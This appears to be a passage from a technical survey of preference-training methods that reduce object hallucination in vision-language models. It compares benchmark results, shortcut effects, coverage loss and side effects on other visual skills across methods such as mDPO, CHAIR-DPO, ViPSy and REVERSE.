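Suppose the preferred answer about the shop photograph is "The toaster is white", and a crop removes only the sign. The answer is still correct for the crop, but the image-side loss lowers its probability given the crop. How often this happens in mDPO depends on the crop, and the paper is unclear about whether the crop keeps less than 20% of the image or removes less than 20%.

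Wang, Zhou and colleagues also tried other altered images with Bunny:

| Altered image | Descriptions with a false object | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (no image-side loss) | 40.3% | 2.36 |
| Random other image | 40.7% | 2.81 |
| Crop, 20–50% | 33.7% | 2.92 |
| Standard distortions (MoCo v2) | 32.3% | 2.82 |
| Crop, 0–20% | 27.0% | 2.96 |

A random image almost always contradicts the answer, but using one did not reduce the rate of false objects in descriptions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue that random images are too easy to tell apart from the original. The MoCo v2 distortions are meant to produce a similar image, so the answer should often still fit, yet they lowered the rate by 8 points. The image-side loss can evidently help even when the altered image doesn't clearly contradict the answer, so it is hard to attribute the gains to the model learning what is missing.

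LPOI's masks are better targeted, but a model may infer a hidden object from its surroundings. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is partly why they added the red circle.

### Traces of the alteration

In the basic version of this loss, the altered image is always the dispreferred side, so the model may learn to recognise alteration itself. A crop has unusual framing, a generated object may have odd edges, and LPOI's red circle marks the masked images. The model cannot rank several masked images by the circle alone, but it can rank them by the size of the blank patch, regardless of what the patch covers. In P2-DPO, the extra crop appears only on the preferred side. EMPO uses CLIP to check that an edited region matches its new label, but this does not rule out visible traces of editing.

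Deng and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by comparing images generated entirely from text with images made by editing a single detail of the original. The average CLIP similarity score was 94.7 for the edited images and 72.9 for the synthetic ones. During training, the edited pairs were harder for models to rank correctly, as one would expect if the synthetic images were easy to recognize.

Edited images also raised the average benchmark score for all five earlier methods on two models, by 0.08 to 1.23 points. Ordinary DPO, one of those methods, gained up to 1.11 points even though it uses no dispreferred image. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than the dispreferred image, perhaps the more closely matched answers that accompany the edits.

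S-VCO, the method of Wu, Sun and colleagues, is a more direct defence. It trains on answers that describe the original image and answers that describe the edited one, and in each case prefers the image that matches the answer. The model therefore cannot identify the preferred image just by detecting the edit. S-VCO improved LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B by an average of 8.59% across benchmarks, compared with 5.98% for the one-sided version. S-VCO also trains the model on a second set of correct answers, so the difference may not come entirely from blocking the shortcut.

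Deng and colleagues instead put both images in the same prompt, tell the model which one to describe, and compare two answers. Both sides of the comparison then contain the traces, and $Z$ cancels again. With edited images, their full method averaged 63.35 on the same model, compared with 62.02 for mDPO.

### One probability for many claims

Even with a perfect edit, the loss scores the answer only as a whole. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a few words can lower the loss for the entire answer. Suppose the answer is "A white toaster stands next to a steel kettle, and the sign reads SALE", and the altered image lacks the kettle. If the words about the kettle raise the gap between the two log-ratios by 6, the words about the toaster leave it unchanged, and the words about the sign lower it by 1, the total is still +5. The loss falls to 0.474, although the model has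 learned nothing about the toaster and relies slightly less on the image for the sign.

The loss can also raise the probability of false claims in the preferred answer. If that answer mentions a microwave that is not in the true image, the loss can make "microwave" more probable given that image, just as it does for the correct words around it.

Two methods focus the comparison on the relevant words, with little effect. Removing EMPO's extra weight on object words raised the hallucination rate from 7.2% to 7.5%. Deng and colleagues restrict one part of their loss to the words that describe the edit, and dropping this restriction lowered their average score by 0.25 points.

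Their retest of mDPO on LLaVA-OneVision-7B suggests that the benefit does not extend to every kind of claim. With synthetic images, mDPO scored 95.7 on AMBER's questions about whether objects exist, compared with 92.4 for ordinary DPO. On questions about relations, it scored 74.8, below both DPO (82.9) and the untrained model (76.0).

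## Which errors fall after training, and what else changes

Most of the hallucination rates in the preceding sections count mentions of objects that are not in the image. A lower rate does not show that the model also makes fewer errors about colours, positions or actions. It does not even show that the model identifies objects more accurately, because a model that mentions fewer objects will also make fewer mistakes.

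### From absent objects to other errors

AMBER's yes-or-no questions allow a comparison by kind of error. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains LLaVA-1.5 on preference pairs in three stages, from easy to hard. The table shows the smaller model's scores before training and after the first stage.

| Kind of question | Before | After the first stage |
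|---|---|---|
| Existence | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Action | 83.1 | 85.4 |
| Number | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| State | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Relation | 69.1 | 59.9 |

A stronger tendency to answer "no" could explain the two largest changes, since "no" is always correct for AMBER's existence questions but not for its relation questions. It is probably not the whole explanation, because the other scores rose too. In the retest described earlier, mDPO also gained on existence questions and lost slightly on relation questions.

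SENTINEL gives a cleaner test of transfer because it labels sentences only by whether the objects they mention are in the image. Nam and Jeong tested the trained model on CV-Bench, which has 2,638 questions about counting, spatial relations, depth and distance. The model scored 61.9% both before and after training, although the share of its descriptions with a false object fell from 51.3% to 5.3%. Training against false objects evidently did little for counting or spatial judgment, at least when the model answers direct questions.

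A larger improvement in a model's descriptions does not always come with a larger improvement in its answers to questions. Training LLaVA-1.5 with EMPO left far fewer false objects in its descriptions when the preference pairs came from RLAIF-V than when they came from POVID. Yet Wu, Shi and colleagues found that the two trained models answered almost the same share of AMBER's questions correctly, 82.4% and 82.7%, up from 73.5% before training.

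*Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (2026) also tests the other direction, from relations to objects. Its method targets wrong actions and interactions, but it also improved results on spatial relations, by between 0.8% and 23.6% relative to the original models, and matched or beat those models on POPE's questions about objects. This does not show that lessons about relations carry over to objects, because a method that enhances visual information may help with several kinds of error at once.

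### Fewer false claims, fewer claims or vaguer claims

A model can lower its hallucination rate by making fewer false claims, fewer claims altogether, or vaguer ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, which introduces CHAIR-DPO, includes a pair of captions that shows all three. LLaVA-1.5 used 86 words to describe a picture of a woman painting a green wall. After training, its caption had 52 words and no longer mentioned two invented people and an invented chair. It also left out the wall's colour and a couch, which the paper does not mark as false, but it added one correct detail, the woman's glasses.

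Blurring the images can lower the rate too. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters described AMBER's photographs with and without blur. With the stronger of two blur settings, the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 32.8% to 26.7% because the model mentioned less, not because it saw better. Coverage fell from 47.6% to 42.6%, and the share of mentioned objects that were false rose from 6.8% to 7.6%.

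Coverage makes it possible to estimate how much of an improvement comes from mentioning less. Suppose the images contain 100 labelled objects. If a model mentions $C$ of them, and a share $h$ of all its mentions is false, the number of false objects is about

$$F = C\,\frac{h}{1-h}$$

Before OPA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5 has a $C$ of 51.6 and an $h$ of 0.077, so $F$ is 4.3. After OPA-DPO, $C$ is 45.5 and $h$ is 0.026, so $F$ is 1.2. If the model had mentioned fewer objects but made errors at the old rate, $F$ would still be 3.8. Mentioning fewer objects therefore accounts for 0.5 of the 3.1 drop, or 16%.

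The table repeats this calculation for other methods. MFPO, like mDPO, is a preference method with an image-side loss. REVERSE, from *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), teaches a model to mark doubtful phrases as it writes, rather than training it on preferences. When the probability of such a mark exceeds a threshold, the software goes back and tries again. The table uses REVERSE's strict setting.

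| Method on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Coverage | False objects per 100 real ones | Part of the drop from mentioning less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.6% | 4.3 | – |
| MFPO | 55.7% | 2.4 | None |
| RLAIF-V | 50.4% | 1.6 | 4% |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues | 48.6% | 1.2 | 8% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 46.6% | 1.4 | 15% |
| OPA-DPO | 45.5% | 1.2 | 16% |
| REVERSE, strict | 26.9% | 1.1 | 65% |

The coverage and error rates come from Yu, Xu and colleagues and from the CHAIR-DPO paper. By this estimate, most of the improvement from preference training is real, because the objects the models still mention are much more often in the image. But the estimate probably understates the role of caution, because a cautious model drops its most doubtful mentions first, and those are false more often than average.

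Vagueness is harder to detect. A model that writes "a toaster" instead of "a white toaster" loses no coverage, since coverage counts only objects. MMHal-Bench's score from 0 to 6 can help because it also takes informativeness into account. Yu, Xu and colleagues' model averaged 3.01 and RLAIF-V 3.00, although the first hallucinated in 30% of its answers and the second in 38%. RLAIF-V's answers must have been more informative.

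Some labels even favour evasive answers. The rubric that Yu, Xu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 for labelling their training data also runs from 0 to 6. An uninformative answer without a hallucination gets 3, while a very informative one with a hallucination gets 2. In one of the rubric's examples, a photograph shows the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas", and a model answers that the place is an airport whose location cannot be determined. The rubric counts this answer as free of hallucination, but the slogan identifies the location, so the answer is wrong about the image. A classifier trained on such labels may let evasive answers into the preferred half of the pairs.

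HaloQuest, a test with open-ended questions, shows the downside of too much caution. Some of its questions have a false premise, some lack the context needed to answer them, and others are answerable but visually difficult. The table shows the share of questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly with and without REVERSE.

| Setting | False premise | Missing context | Visually difficult | Average |
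|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.1% | 10.7% | 39.5% | 22.6% |
| REVERSE, default | 31.8% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| REVERSE, strict | 29.4% | 58.8% | 18.7% | 32.3% |

The average rises with each step, but accuracy on the visually difficult questions falls by more than half. Part of the gain comes from a second prompt. REVERSE often produced an empty answer, and Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues then asked the model to point out the false premise or the missing information.

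### Training on the measure itself

CHAIR-DPO chooses its preference pairs using CHAIR, the usual measure of how often a model mentions objects that aren't in the image. LLaVA-1.5 writes two answers to each prompt, and an object detector lists which of COCO's 80 kinds of object are in the image. The answer with the smaller share of false objects becomes the preferred response. Pairs with equal scores are dropped because neither answer is preferred, which removes nearly 90% of the data and leaves about 70,000 pairs. From the versions of the model saved during training, the researchers keep the one with the lowest CHAIR score on 500 held-out examples.

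When a measure is used as a training target, its flaws affect what the model learns. Suppose one answer about the shop photograph is "A woman is looking at a toaster and a microwave" and the other is "A woman is shopping". One of the three objects in the first answer is false and the second answer has no false objects, so the second is preferred even though it describes less. If the detector misses a small object, a correct mention of that object also counts as false.

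Two of the paper's three hallucination tests use the same COCO object list as the training. The third, AMBER, is more independent because it has its own, much longer list. The share of mentioned objects that were false fell by 82% on Object HalBench, 74% on COCO captions and 61% on AMBER. The smaller drop on AMBER would be expected if the model had partly learned the measure, but the 61% drop also shows that it learned something more general. These scores do not cover attributes or relations.

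The strength of the training also matters. The parameter $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 cut the share of AMBER descriptions with a false object from 18.4% to 14.7%, but it also reduced coverage from 48.7% to 46.6%. Coverage was 51.7% before training.

Results on the general benchmarks, which do not depend on CHAIR, differ between two models. With $\beta = 0.2$, LLaVA-1.5 gained a point on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, and lost 1.7 points on AI2D, a test on diagrams. LLaVA-MORE-8B, which combines the same design with a newer language model, lost 2.6 points on MMMU and 2.8 on AI2D. The CHAIR-DPO paper calls this loss acceptable given the reduction in hallucination, but that depends on what people use the model for.

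### Effects on other visual skills

Nam and Jeong tested trained versions of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on four benchmarks that ask direct questions. HallusionBench has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about charts, maps, optical illusions and other images. MMStar has 1,500 questions that are meant to be unanswerable without the image. MMVP has 150 pairs of images that look different to people but have similar CLIP embeddings, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. CV-Bench, mentioned above, tests counting and spatial judgment.

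| Method | HallusionBench | MMStar | MMVP | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.8% | 33.4% | 23.3% | 61.9% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 41.8% | 20.1% | 12.0% | 27.8% |
| HALVA | 48.8% | 32.7% | 23.3% | 61.3% |
| HA-DPO | 48.1% | 32.7% | 22.6% | 61.4% |
| POVID | 46.5% | 33.6% | 25.3% | 62.6% |
| TPR | 39.8% | 33.2% | 29.3% | 63.6% |
| RLAIF-V | 35.1% | 34.0% | 24.0% | 42.4% |
| OPA-DPO | 47.9% | 32.8% | 28.0% | 59.5% |
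| SENTINEL | 47.6% | 33.6% | 24.6% | 61.9% |
| ViPSy | 48.1% | 35.4% | 30.6% | 64.4% |

Most methods changed these scores by only a few points. Among the methods that greatly reduced hallucination, RLAIF-V was the exception, losing nearly 12 points on HallusionBench and 20 on CV-Bench. Peng and colleagues report almost the same drop on HallusionBench, from 46.9% to 35.4%, so that loss is not one laboratory's mistake.

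The training probably did not damage the model's vision overall. RLAIF-V's scores on MMStar and MMVP rose slightly. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, the model lost about 3 points on each of two short-answer tests, VQAv2 and TextVQA, and gained 1.4 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

Another plausible explanation is that the model phrases its answers differently after training. Guessing on yes-or-no questions should give about 50%, so a score of 35% suggests that the model favors the wrong answer or that the scoring software cannot read many of its answers as "yes" or "no". LLaVA-RLHF also scored below chance on MMStar, with 20.1% where guessing among four options would give 25%. In a related result, Wu, Shi and colleagues found that after ordinary DPO, LLaVA-1.5's perception score on MME, which uses yes-or-no questions, fell from 1,497 to 1,357, while its score on the open-ended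 LLaVA-Bench rose from 60.6 to 66.4.

Still, a new answer style does not easily explain why RLAIF-V lost so much on CV-Bench and nothing on MMStar, since both are multiple-choice. Counting the unreadable answers would show how much of the loss is real.

ViPSy improved on all four tests. It gained 7.3 points on MMVP (11 pairs of images), 2.0 on MMStar and 2.5 on CV-Bench. These gains are unlikely to be chance, because the standard deviations over five repetitions of the method were 1.9, 0.7 and 0.4 points. They may not come from the preference pairs alone, because ViPSy also trains the image encoder. Simple classifiers that used the encoder's output became slightly more accurate, and the encoder's score on a test of separating objects from their surroundings rose from 34.7% to 35.9%.

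### Smaller gains on newer models

Nam and Jeong also applied ViPSy to four newer open models, using preference pairs built from each model's own answers. The first two result columns show the share of descriptions with a false object before and after training, and the last two show accuracy.

| Model | Object HalBench | AMBER | HallusionBench | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.3% → 4.0% | 36.8% → 9.6% | 46.8% → 48.1% | 61.9% → 64.4% |
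| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 11.6% → 9.6% | 8.3% → 7.8% | 50.8% → 54.6% | 55.0% → 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.0% → 7.6% | 26.4% → 23.3% | 57.7% → 60.4% | 78.3% → 78.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.3% → 7.3% | 24.6% → 17.3% | 64.2% → 65.4% | 81.6% → 81.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.6% → 5.0% | 38.8% → 29.4% | 56.0% → 57.7% | 75.8% → 76.4% |

On Object HalBench, the newer models improved by only two to six descriptions out of 300, a relative drop of 11% to 17%, compared with 92% for LLaVA-1.5. Their lower starting rates explain only part of this difference, since Kimi-VL started with a higher rate than LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER, yet its rate fell by a quarter while LLaVA-1.5's fell by three quarters. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which judged the answers, is also much further ahead of LLaVA-1.5 than of the newer models, so the newer models may have gained less from its judgments.

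Nam and Jeong do not report coverage, but the two AMBER rates roughly indicate how many objects each model mentions. If errors are independent, the rates imply that Kimi-VL mentions about eight objects per description both before and after training, which suggests that its claims became more accurate. For InternVL3.5, the estimate drops from about six to five, so part of its improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects. For mPLUG-Owl3, the estimate is below two, so its low AMBER rate may reflect very short descriptions.

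REVERSE had a similarly small effect on descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 35.9% to 34.4%, and coverage barely changed. Qwen's instruction data are not public, so Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues had to fine-tune the original model on LLaVA's data first to make the comparison fair. The starting rate may therefore not represent the released model. On HaloQuest, average accuracy rose from 33.5% to 45.1%, but accuracy on the visually difficult questions fell from 51.6% to 41.8%, the same pattern as with LLaVA-1.5.
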